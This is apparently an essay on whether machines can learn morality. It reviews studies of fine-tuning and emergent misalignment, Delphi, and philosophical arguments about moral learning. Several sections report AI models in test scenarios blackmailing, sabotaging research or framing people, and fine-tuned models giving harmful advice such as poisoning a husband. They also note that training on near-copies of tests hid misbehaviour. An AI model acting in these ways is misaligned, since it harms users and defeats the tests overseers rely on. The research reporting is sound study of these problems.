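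This bears on McDowell's doubts that morality can be written down. A rule against irreversible actions doesn't settle whether switching off a program is one, and a subrule about that would need interpreting too. If the model also knows the reason for the rule, perhaps that people should stay able to correct mistakes, the self-serving reading makes little sense. But the subrules did help. The figures also come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be what drove their behaviour.

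### Teaching by giving advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported similar findings in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two sets of findings aren't fully independent, because Kutasov and two others worked on both projects. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did something like this 22% of the time.

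To correct the model's behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. Fine-tuning on these reduced misconduct only to 15%. For a second set, they instructed the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about its ethical position, then deleted the instruction before training. The AI again resisted, but its responses now discussed why the harmful act would be wrong instead of ignoring it. Fine-tuning on this set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the set to some 85 million tokens.

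Three million tokens of examples in which an AI gives advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In the advice examples, a user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the AI for advice. The AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues left out one step of the recipe at a time to find out which ones mattered. When Claude did not improve the users' questions, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude is given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites each answer, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The dilemmas were therefore of little use without carefully written answers.

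The two sets of temptation transcripts differed in more than whether they gave reasons, which weakens the case for the conclusion Kutasov and colleagues lean towards, that reasons teach better than actions. The plain transcripts were roughly what Claude would have written anyway, so it had little to learn from them. In the most successful version, the deleted instruction also told the model to be transparent, keep to established norms and leave final decisions to humans, which is close to describing the behaviour the test was looking for. A cleaner comparison would pair the same actions with equally long reasoning about something other than ethics.

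Their warning about the near-copies is better supported. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on transcripts of this kind, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such transcripts. Training on near-copies of the test had made the test mostly unable to detect the problem. The nursery's report sorter had a perfect record because its training and test overlapped in a similar way.

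Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4, faced with the same temptation, was more likely to misbehave when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its earlier safety training had apparently taught it partly how Claude behaves, rather than how anyone should behave, much as a child might learn that a rule holds at nursery but not at his grandmother's.

### How bad code led to bad advice

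Small sets of examples can do as much harm as good. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how it praised Nazis and told a user who'd had enough of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selection of open questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

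The 6,000 examples fit the lesson "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the user without telling him", which applies to subjects other than code, such as muffins. In a control experiment recounted in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the original team trained other models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, which supports the view that the original models had learned the second lesson. Although the answers were identical, what the models learned from them depended on what the answers seemed to show about whoever gave them.

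Examples can affect a model's answers without changing its internal numbers. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) describes experiments that put the bad examples only in the prompt. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject, and the effect sometimes appeared with just two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible.

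Good conduct can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of measures, including in areas the training did not cover.

### Why does a narrow lesson spread?

One explanation is that the examples bring out a bad character the model already learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it a new one. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that becomes stronger after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, the pattern is strongest on quotations from morally dubious people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening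 it made a misaligned model give fewer of them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found further support in a smaller model, which had a structure related to personas before any fine-tuning. Blocking this structure throughout training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference.

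In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on bad examples tended to give worse answers to questions that were more similar to those examples. They reject the idea that the whole model turns into a villain. They measured similarity as distance in the model's internal representations from before the fine-tuning, and the average rank correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). A model that was only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. When they rewrote some of the training sets in a different format, for example turning bad medical advice into computer code, misalignment dropped by about half on average, although the content was the same.

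Some of the effect may not be moral at all. *Position* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences, which harm nobody. About 6% of the models' coherent answers counted as misaligned, similar to some results for insecure code. Perhaps any sufficiently odd training slightly disturbs a model's good behaviour, but that can't fully explain the effect, because control datasets produced almost no misalignment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. In that study, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on thirteen problematic datasets and, for twelve of these, also on a control set with the same prompts and good answers. They consider it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects, and they found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

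The persona and similarity accounts differ on what spreads, but both explain the spread by what the model was like before fine-tuning. As with Alizadeh and colleagues' moral labels, the examples seem mainly to select from what the model has already learned, which would explain how even two examples can change its behaviour on subjects they never mention. This also makes small datasets risky, because a developer who chooses the examples doesn't choose everything the model associates with them.

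### Good everywhere except at sea

Goodman's problem can also concern rules that a sane learner might adopt. Dubiński and colleagues produced something close to a moral version of grue by fine-tuning models on recipes. In one set, 80% of the recipes were ordinary and contained no fish, while the other 20% were for fish dishes that each included a poisonous ingredient.

The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers on the standard tests. Its misalignment had generalised well beyond recipes, but only to prompts related to the sea. It behaved well when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave a misaligned answer 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%, compared with zero for a road trip.

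Most people who found out that a cook had been poisoning the fish would distrust the cook and not feel safe ordering the lamb either. The model seems to have learned a lesson about fish instead. Its examples supported that lesson just as well, or arguably better, since four-fifths of them were harmless. A tester who had never seen the recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing trips.

Other apparent cures also left some misalignment behind. The models that learned insecure code from classroom requests had looked fine, but when Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like those requests, the GPT-4.1 versions gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, while the GPT-4o versions hardly ever did. OpenAI had found that training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring its rate of misaligned answers on the test questions back to zero. *An Emergent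 Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to repair a model almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely due to the length of the responses. After they evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### When the examples disagree with the explanation

In most of these experiments, the explanation and the examples supported the same lesson. Baines and colleagues made them conflict in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter, under which they assign each voyage based on crews' skill, specialty and recent workload. Others read about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew chosen under the Charter was also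 the cheapest.

On new voyages where the cheapest crew was not the one the Charter called for, the largest model followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had read about the Charter, and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about costs. This is better evidence than the cheese example that what a model reads can decide which lesson it draws from ambiguous examples. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher ignored the Charter to save money, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 13% of the time instead of 90%.

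Baines and colleagues present this as a weakness of the method, and for a developer it is one, because stray examples are hard to keep out of training data. But the learning itself looks quite sensible. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both policies, so they can't show which is right. Only the 164 can, and all of them favour the cheaper crew. Even a trainee who assumed that one decision in twenty was a mistake could hardly put that down to chance. A sensible trainee might, however, ask someone whether the Charter was still in force, which the model had no way to do.

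The explanation offers some protection against bad demonstrations when it concerns misconduct. When Baines and colleagues repeated the email tests, they reversed 2% of the demonstrations to contradict the spec. Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had read the documents, compared with 65% if it hadn't. With 20% of the demonstrations reversed, the model that had read the documents was back to its original rate.

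Later training can also erase the effect of the reading. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models that trained on 340 million tokens of stories about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, and then learned to reason about mathematics and code. The kind of story made no consistent difference on realistic tests. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of reading about the constitution lasted through further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. A Google DeepMind team that adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash credits the chat demonstrations with making the new traits robust.

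### Did the models understand the reasons?

Li and colleagues hoped that their models would learn to do "the right thing for the right reasons", a goal close to the reasons standard. A learner that understands the purpose of a set of rules should also follow the rules it has not seen demonstrated. Baines and colleagues tested this by demonstrating only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Their largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time when it had read about the Charter and 19% when it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

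That is some transfer, but less than one would hope for from somebody who understood the Charter. However, the Charter gave a learner little to understand. The documents said that the dispatchers applied the rules because their objective was to apply the rules exactly, which makes the Charter a bare set of rules in Li and colleagues' sense. One would not expect a learner to extend such rules very well to new cases, just as one would not expect it of a child who is told "because I say so".

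The models could repeat the rules they had read without following them. After the 164 contrary examples, the model that now usually hired the cheapest crew discussed and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before. People also break rules they endorse, but they generally notice, or someone points it out to them.

Kutasov and colleagues observed a related gap in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. These models did better on questions about its content, and the higher-scoring ones also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite the text. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

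## Does learning what people approve of amount to learning what is right?

A model could learn exactly what its developers intended and still be wrong, because the developers might be wrong. Suppose the nursery staff all think that a child who wets himself should stand in the corner. A program trained on their reports will learn to approve of this. By the verdict standard it has learned well, but most people today would call what it learned cruel.

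### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is so to claims about what ought to be so without explaining how. Applied to machine learning, his complaint becomes an argument:

1. A learner's training data record facts about what people say, do and approve of.
2. No set of such facts entails that anyone ought to do anything.
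3. A learner can learn only what its data entail.
4. So a learner trained on such data learns what people think is right, and never what is right.

The third premise is false as it stands. The emeralds examined so far don't entail that the next one will be green, yet people have learned that emeralds are green. Railton (2017) points out in *Moral Learning* that Hume thought causal and moral beliefs both go beyond the evidence for them. With both kinds of belief, the mind extends a pattern to new cases, and experience then strengthens or overturns the belief.

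An objector can repair the argument by claiming that moral data contain no error signal, meaning nothing that would reveal a mistaken verdict when everyone who supplies the verdicts shares the mistake. Someone who expects a green emerald and digs up a blue one finds out that she was wrong. But if a program predicts that the staff will approve of the corner, the result can show at most that they don't approve, not that the corner is cruel.

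Philosophers have disputed the second premise too. John Searle argued in 1964 that if a man has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. Critics answered that the argument needs an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises.

The first premise fits a file of labelled verdicts well, but fits pretraining text less well. That text also describes what happened to children who stood in corners and how they felt about it years later, and it includes arguments by people who disagreed with their neighbours. These are still facts about what people wrote, but they give a learner something to weigh against the majority's verdict.

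If the original argument worked, it would also show that children can't learn right from wrong. The boy with the truck has only his father's scoldings, other people's conduct and whatever he sees happen, and none of it entails an "ought". Anyone who thinks the argument applies to machines but not to children has to name something that children have and machines lack. Hume would have named sympathy, which lets a person feel some of what others feel.

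Railton points out that learning is a "success term". Nobody can learn that Paris is the capital of Spain, because that is false. A theory of moral learning therefore seems to need a view about which moral beliefs are true, but he thinks it can rely instead on criteria that rival moral theories share. Under these criteria, moral judgements should be impartial, general and consistent, and should not rest on special authority. They should also guide thought and action, and treat harm and benefit to the people affected as relevant in themselves.

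These criteria can expose some mistakes before anyone has settled which moral theory is correct. For example, a member of staff who approves of the corner for other people's children but not for her own is not being impartial. The criteria don't settle every question, since two people could meet all of them and still disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge. A program would also have trouble meeting them if its only ground for a verdict were that its trainers gave that verdict.

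### A textbook of 1.7 million verdicts

Delphi is the best-known attempt to teach a machine morality from people's verdicts. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model that already did well on common-sense questions. They trained it on the Norm Bank, a dataset they assembled from earlier collections of moral judgements. The Norm Bank has about 1.7 million items, but they are less varied than that number suggests, because about 87% are reworkings of 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit, short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. For instance, a rule that it's okay to turn down a trip also appears with its verdict reversed, as a statement for Delphi to reject. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, according to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through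 the Delphi experiment* (2025).

The researchers used people's approval both to train Delphi and to test it. On cases held back from training, Delphi scored 92.8%, averaged across free-form and yes-or-no answers. An answer of either kind counted as right if most of three crowdworkers found it plausible. Without any examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Both are old models now, and 30 examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score to 82.8%.

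Delphi scored a surprising 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the items, or about 1,400, and the rest added only about six points. As with Alizadeh and colleagues' models, most of its ability seems to have come from earlier training.

Delphi could also adjust its verdict to the circumstances. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On 259 cases that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test this ability, Delphi scored 88.7%, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.

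Delphi also gave some absurd verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it judged it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there regard it as unclean. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on the statements about human rights that Alizadeh and colleagues later used. It got 1.3% of them wrong overall, but 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people.

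### Can a description be prejudiced?

Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that greater accuracy could not fix Delphi, because the project misunderstood what moral verdicts are. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the actual weight. Anyone can check that average by weighing the ox, but moral questions have no answer that people can verify in this way, so averaging verdicts treats the majority's view as correct. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce that hostility.

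Suppose 101 people independently judge whether an act is wrong. If each of them is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's rate to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. A program that predicts this majority perfectly will then be wrong almost every time. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify one, but they call discrimination against Roma unethical whatever the majority thinks, so they also need some standard besides majority opinion.

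Jiang and colleagues designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to prescribe a "moral truth". They never claimed that it had found the right answers, and they don't endorse everything in the Norm Bank. They also thought that learning from many people's examples would leave less room for their own values than starting from principles would. Talat and colleagues don't accept that prediction can stay neutral. When a program answers "it's wrong" about a case that nobody has judged, it is in effect telling the user what not to do, whatever its makers intended.

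Predicting a moral judgement does not always amount to making one. A pollster who predicts that most Americans will disapprove of a new tax isn't disapproving of it, and Jiang and colleagues could have worded Delphi's answers as predictions of the same kind. But they did not keep to description. An accurate prediction of a prejudiced population's judgements will be prejudiced too, and a purely descriptive project should count that as a success. Jiang and colleagues instead assumed that every group should have every human right, and treated any answer from Delphi that contradicted this as bias. They also used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards kinder stories. Both decisions were reasonable, but they depended on a view of what is right that did not come from the Norm Bank.

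Someone who disagrees with Delphi also has nobody to argue with. The crowdworkers could defend the judgements they gave, but they don't control the new ones the program produces, and no single person holds the resulting mixture of views. Talat and colleagues consider this a serious loss because they think moral views develop through debate and dissent. Current chatbots do give reasons and respond to objections, but it is still unclear who should be held responsible for their verdicts.

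One alternative to averaging everyone's judgements is to choose the judges. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes training machines on data from the people who are most competent or morally mature for the task at hand. The philosopher John Rawls was also selective about judges in the procedure he proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in people's moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi to this procedure, but Rawls wanted reasonable, well-informed and sympathetic people who had nothing to gain from the answer, which is a demanding standard for crowdworkers. It is difficult to identify such people without already knowing which judgements are right. Hagendorff would draw on psychological theories of moral development and personality, but he acknowledges that these contain their own assumptions about what a good person is like.

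### What would reveal a mistake?

Whether a learner can learn what is right from people's verdicts depends partly on what rightness is, a question in metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies the nature of morality. On the simplest form of relativism, an act is right if one's society approves of it. Learning what people approve of would then be learning what is right, and a good opinion poll could be used to correct the learner's mistakes. But this view also implies that a person who condemned slavery in a slaveholding town was mistaken until enough of the neighbours agreed.

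Moral realists think that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. On this view, people's verdicts are imperfect evidence of what is right, like readings from inaccurate thermometers. A machine that learns from many people who make different mistakes can judge more accurately than any one of them. If they all make the same mistake, the machine will make it too, unless it has another source of evidence about what is right.

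Under moral realism, how a learner could check people's judgements against moral facts depends on what kind of facts they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* says they might concern something like the will of God, belong to a realm of their own, or be part of the natural world. If wrongness is something natural, such as damage to people's interests, a learner could check a verdict on making children stand in the corner against what happens to those children. If moral facts have a realm of their own, it is hard to say how a person or a machine could check a verdict against them. The article also describes the worry that if moral feelings developed because they helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce, they may have nothing to do with moral truth. People would then be no better placed than Delphi to judge what is right.

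Constructivists think that what is right is whatever a suitable procedure would produce, such as the principles people would agree on under fair conditions. Lenman (2015) notes in *Scepticism about Intuition* that Rawls later defended a political version of this view, in opposition to what he called rational intuitionism. For a constructivist, people's verdicts are inputs to the procedure, and a learner is mistaken if it keeps a verdict that the procedure would reject. If the procedure is reflective equilibrium, the error signal is a conflict between two judgements, or between a judgement and a principle.

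Jiang and colleagues built a system that uses conflicts in roughly this way. Given a case such as "mass genocide for greater good", it rephrases the case, breaks it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Then it marks the verdicts that contradict each other and looks for the answer that best resolves the contradictions. This improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions but lowered it by 2% on the Norm Bank. The ten rules stay fixed, however, whereas in reflective equilibrium the principles sometimes have to change too. Looking for contradictions would also do little to correct a person whose prejudices were consistent.

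Expressivists think that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, roughly disapproval of stealing, rather than describing a fact. On this view, a boy who comes to share his father's disapproval has learned the lesson without having to infer an "ought" from an "is". A program that predicts "it's wrong" may have learned only that people disapprove. People can still find fault with their own attitudes, as when a man discovers that his contempt for a neighbour rests on a false rumour. A machine with no attitudes could find fault only with its predictions of other people's attitudes.

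### Good learners with bad teachers

Railton argues that experience trains moral intuition the way it trains other skills, and James Woodward and John Allman have also defended intuitions as products of sophisticated learning. If they are right, people's verdicts may deserve some trust as moral evidence even when nobody can explain them.

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) retells one of Railton's examples. A defence lawyer in a murder trial has presented strong evidence but senses that she is failing to reach the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Years of practice have trained this sense, and she is right to trust it about juries. But if juries supplied the feedback in those years, she learned how to persuade jurors, a skill that would have served her just as well if her client had been guilty.

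*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, accepts that sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, but argues that philosophers must still give reasons to trust those intuitions before relying on them. A good learning mechanism can learn from bad feedback. Greene says a good intuition requires training cases that represent the ones the learner will face, and feedback that matches the values that matter. He imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison. The food is rewarding every time, so the rat learns to keep eating it.

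Greene expects moral training to go wrong most often on questions where groups disagree, because each group's training may simply reinforce its own side. Killoren, in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, asks whether there are good reasons to think that acting on one's intuitions is no better than tossing a coin. Acting on intuitions trained by bad enough feedback could be worse, since a coin is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

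Greene and Railton disagree less than this suggests. Railton had already written that empathy and statistical learning "are not magic" and that biased experience leads to biased responses. He is more hopeful because he thinks learners get feedback from more than other people's approval. By imagining how things are for others, they can judge who is being harmed largely independently of local norms. The boy can see that the child in the corner is crying, even if every adult says being there will do him good. This seems the most promising answer to the repaired objection, because the crying is a possible error signal that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. The answer is less helpful for people the learner never sees.

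People with unreliable feelings might also learn when to distrust them. Hutton (2025) argues in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* that when moderately virtuous people have an unfitting emotion, they often get warning signs, such as unease about the emotion or other people's reactions. Someone who notices these signs can still form reliable moral beliefs. For example, a father who feels uncomfortable after scolding a tired child has noticed a warning sign. But the signs can mislead people in a community that shares a mistake. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, and nearly everyone around him would have told him he should feel guilty.

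### Taking somebody's word for it

People accept much of what they know on trust, and it isn't obvious why morality should be different. When a father tells his son that taking things is wrong, he is making a moral claim, not reporting his own opinion. A son who trusts him can believe that claim without having to infer an "ought" from an "is".

Yet relying on other people's word seems odd in moral matters. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking about it further. Taking the friend's word that a train was late would not seem strange. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases, such as eating oysters.

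Sarah McGrath has treated the oddness of deferring to others about morality as a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, so it should make sense to defer to those people. One difficulty is that nobody can independently check who they are, as anyone can check a forecaster's record against the weather.

Like Eleanor, Delphi relied on other people's moral judgements. It could extend them to new cases, such as the bear killed to please a child, an ability Hills counts as part of moral understanding. But it could not explain its answers or tell a good source from a bad one. A learner like this can judge well only where the people it learns from judge well, or where their mistakes happen to cancel out. Eleanor, by contrast, can ask her friend why eating meat is wrong, and if the answer is that pigs suffer on farms, she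 can visit a farm to check.

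## Can a machine revise its moral judgement when experience corrects it?

If Eleanor visits the farm and finds the pigs living well, she could respond in several ways. She could add this farm to the cases she knows and leave her other verdicts alone. She could reverse her verdict on eating these pigs. She could replace her principle against eating meat with one against making animals suffer. Or she could change which facts she considers relevant, if the visit makes her wonder for the first time whether it matters that the pigs die young.

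These revisions differ in how much else has to change with them. A new case may only add to the list of cases. Reversing a verdict also undermines whatever the learner had inferred from it. A new principle can alter the verdict on any case the old one covered, including cases that haven't come up yet. A change in what counts as relevant may require new descriptions of the old cases. For example, if a nursery decides that it matters whether a child was frightened, it will find that most of its old incident reports don't mention fear.

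### Rawls's method

The best-known account of how people should make such changes is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in the 1970s. A person starts with considered judgements, meaning verdicts reached calmly, with confidence and without a personal stake, and then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, either one may be revised. The process continues until the principles and judgements agree, and it can start again whenever a new case upsets the agreement. Rawls took the idea partly from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had described people as adjusting rules of inference and particular inferences to each other in the same way.

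For example, the nursery staff might think that whoever picks up a toy first may keep it for as long as they like. Then one boy rides the only tricycle all morning, and the staff feel he should let someone else have a turn. They could add turn-taking to the rule, or decide their feeling was just sympathy for the girl who cried loudest.

Anderson and colleagues describe the method behind MedEthEx, their program for dilemmas about refused treatment, as essentially Rawls's. The program finds a principle that fits the ethicist's verdicts, the ethicist tries the principle on more cases, and the program amends it if it gives the wrong answer. Because the program always changes the principle to fit the verdict, it can't reject a verdict as mistaken on the grounds that it conflicts with a principle that explains all the others.

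Engineers could build a program that does this by having it assume that a few verdicts are wrong, as the boy did when he treated one scolding in twenty as a mistake. It would then keep a simple rule and discount the occasional verdict that broke it. But if the verdicts in three of a thousand nursery reports break the rule against taking things, the program can't tell from their number whether they are mistakes or correct verdicts from the only three reports about knives.

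### Reversing one verdict

MedEthEx is small enough that we can trace exactly what changes when one judgement is reversed. In its second training case, the doctor should accept a patient's refusal of medicine, even though it is based on false rumours, because the medicine would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus. Suppose the ethicist now decides that a doctor should always try to correct false information that deprives a patient of some benefit.

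As before, H, G and A are the differences between two actions in preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. With the new verdict, trying again is the right action in the virus case, and its row is 0, +2, −2. The same row with its signs reversed becomes an example of what the principle must exclude. MedEthEx looks for the loosest conditions that fit, and restricts as few duties as possible. Working through the examples by hand on this basis gives two clauses where there were four. One action is preferable to another if either of these is true:

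1. A is at least 3.
2. G is at least −1 and A is at least −2.

The doctor should still accept every fully autonomous refusal. Under the old principle, she challenged other refusals only if accepting them would allow some harm or lose a large benefit. Now she should challenge them whenever accepting them would lose any benefit.

The reversal also makes the principle contradict itself in other cases. For the man who refused the rabies vaccine, the rows are 4, 0, −2 for trying again and −4, 0, 2 for accepting. Both satisfy the new second clause, so the principle makes each action preferable to the other. The old principle clearly favoured trying again, and the ethicist has said nothing about rabies. The same contradiction arises in every case where the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the treatment would bring no benefit beyond preventing harm.

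The ethicist can repair this by adding the rabies case with the verdict that the doctor should try again. The method then raises the minimum for G from −1 to 1 and restores the old clause that H must be at least 1 and A at least −2. But the principle no longer gives an answer when a refusal isn't fully autonomous and nothing is at stake, so the ethicist has to supply another case.

MedEthEx thus handles new cases and reversed verdicts well, because it keeps its examples and can relearn the whole principle from them. Once a verdict is retracted, it no longer has any effect on the principle. But MedEthEx cannot change which duties count as relevant. If justice turned out to matter in these dilemmas, somebody would have to add a fourth duty and score every case again.

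### Which verdict should give way?

The ethicist told MedEthEx which verdict to reverse, but people often have to find their own mistakes. One way to do this is the contrast-case method, which Marcello Guarini has explored with his neural networks. People compare two cases that differ in only one respect but have opposite verdicts, and ask whether that difference justifies the opposite verdicts. If it doesn't, at least one verdict has to change.

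Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, applies this kind of reasoning to the thought experiment about a violinist whose life depends on your kidneys. Some people first think that you may disconnect yourself from him but that abortion after rape is wrong. Guarini points out that these verdicts don't contradict each other, and become incoherent only if someone admits that the cases are morally similar and can't name a difference that matters. Some people who reach this point change their minds about abortion.

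Guarini's network gave a verdict on killing to escape a burden that did not match its internal representation of the case. He suggests that such a mismatch could help show which verdicts a person is open to reconsidering. A program could then list its own doubtful verdicts before anyone objects to them. Nobody told the network which cases were similar. Guarini observes that children get little instruction about similarity either, and that they might acquire a sense of it as the network did, as a by-product of learning to classify cases.

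The network could not have made the revision, because it cannot state a reason or consider an objection. Guarini imagines a second process that uses the network's representations to argue about cases, but even that process would need more than similarity to decide which verdict to change. Someone who finds the two cases alike could keep the verdict on abortion and conclude that you must stay connected to the violinist. A further comparison may help, since most people are sure that nobody has to give a stranger a kidney, and this supports the verdict that you may disconnect yourself. But an opponent of abortion can reply that refusing a kidney isn't killing, which returns the argument to the difference it started from.

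A machine could at least make more of these comparisons than a person can. Guarini's 326 cases form 52,975 pairs, which a computer could easily process but no person could think through. Guarini doubts that this would help much. He argues that people never consciously consider more than a few cases at once, and that leaving the work to an external aid omits much of what is important about reflective reasoning. That is a fair objection to calling the result the user's own reflection, but it doesn't show that the machine's list of suspect verdicts would be wrong.

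### Why large networks forget

A language model produces its verdicts from a shared set of internal numbers rather than storing each one separately. Changing those numbers to correct one verdict therefore tends to change other answers too.

A program could judge acts of taking by adding up a number for each feature. If taking counts −1, a protest from the holder counts −1 and a knife counts 0, then taking a truck from a protesting child scores −2, which means wrong. If the developers then train the program only on taking a knife from a protesting child, until that scores +1, the total has to rise by 3. The standard training procedure spreads the rise evenly over the three features present, so taking and a protest now count 0 and a knife counts +1. The program now judges the knife case correctly, but the truck case scores 0, so the program no longer judges taking the truck to be wrong.

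When a neural network is trained on something new, it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught the network to add two, it rapidly lost what it had learned about adding one.

The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old cases in with the new ones. If the developers of the imaginary program train it on the truck and the knife together, it can keep the first two numbers unchanged and raise the knife's number to +3, which gives the right answer for both. But rehearsal requires someone to keep the old cases and to know which are still correct. If the truck turns out to have been the boy's own, rehearsing that scolding will preserve a mistake.

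Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models forgot less when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than when they learned it equally well from fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to what it already does.

Other researchers have tried to edit a model directly by finding the internal numbers most responsible for a particular fact and changing only those. An edit that changes a model's answer about who a person's mother is should also change its answer about who that person's grandmother is. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues found that many edits had counted as successful only because the tests were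 lenient. When models had to answer ordinary questions without help, the success rate fell from over 90% to under 40%.

Moral revisions are harder to edit into a model than facts about mothers, because it is less clear what follows from them. Someone who decides that the corner is a cruel punishment should probably reconsider other public punishments, but perhaps not a quiet talk in the office. Retraining on examples doesn't guarantee that the parts of a model's outlook stay consistent with each other, either. Baines and colleagues' model, for example, kept endorsing the Charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

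Retraining and editing also leave someone other than the model to decide what it should learn. A user can persuade a language model to change its verdict, but the conversation doesn't change the model's internal numbers. Developers choose which complaints to use in the next round of training. A person who learns she was wrong decides what to revise and revises it herself, though people often do both badly.

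### A notebook of corrections

One way to avoid these problems is to store corrections outside the network and leave the network unchanged. *Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system of this kind. When a user asks a moral question, the system searches a collection of corrections for the one closest in meaning. If the match is close enough, the system adds that correction before the question in the language model's input. Otherwise, it can notify the user and prompt them for guidance, which is useful for a learner with limited experience.

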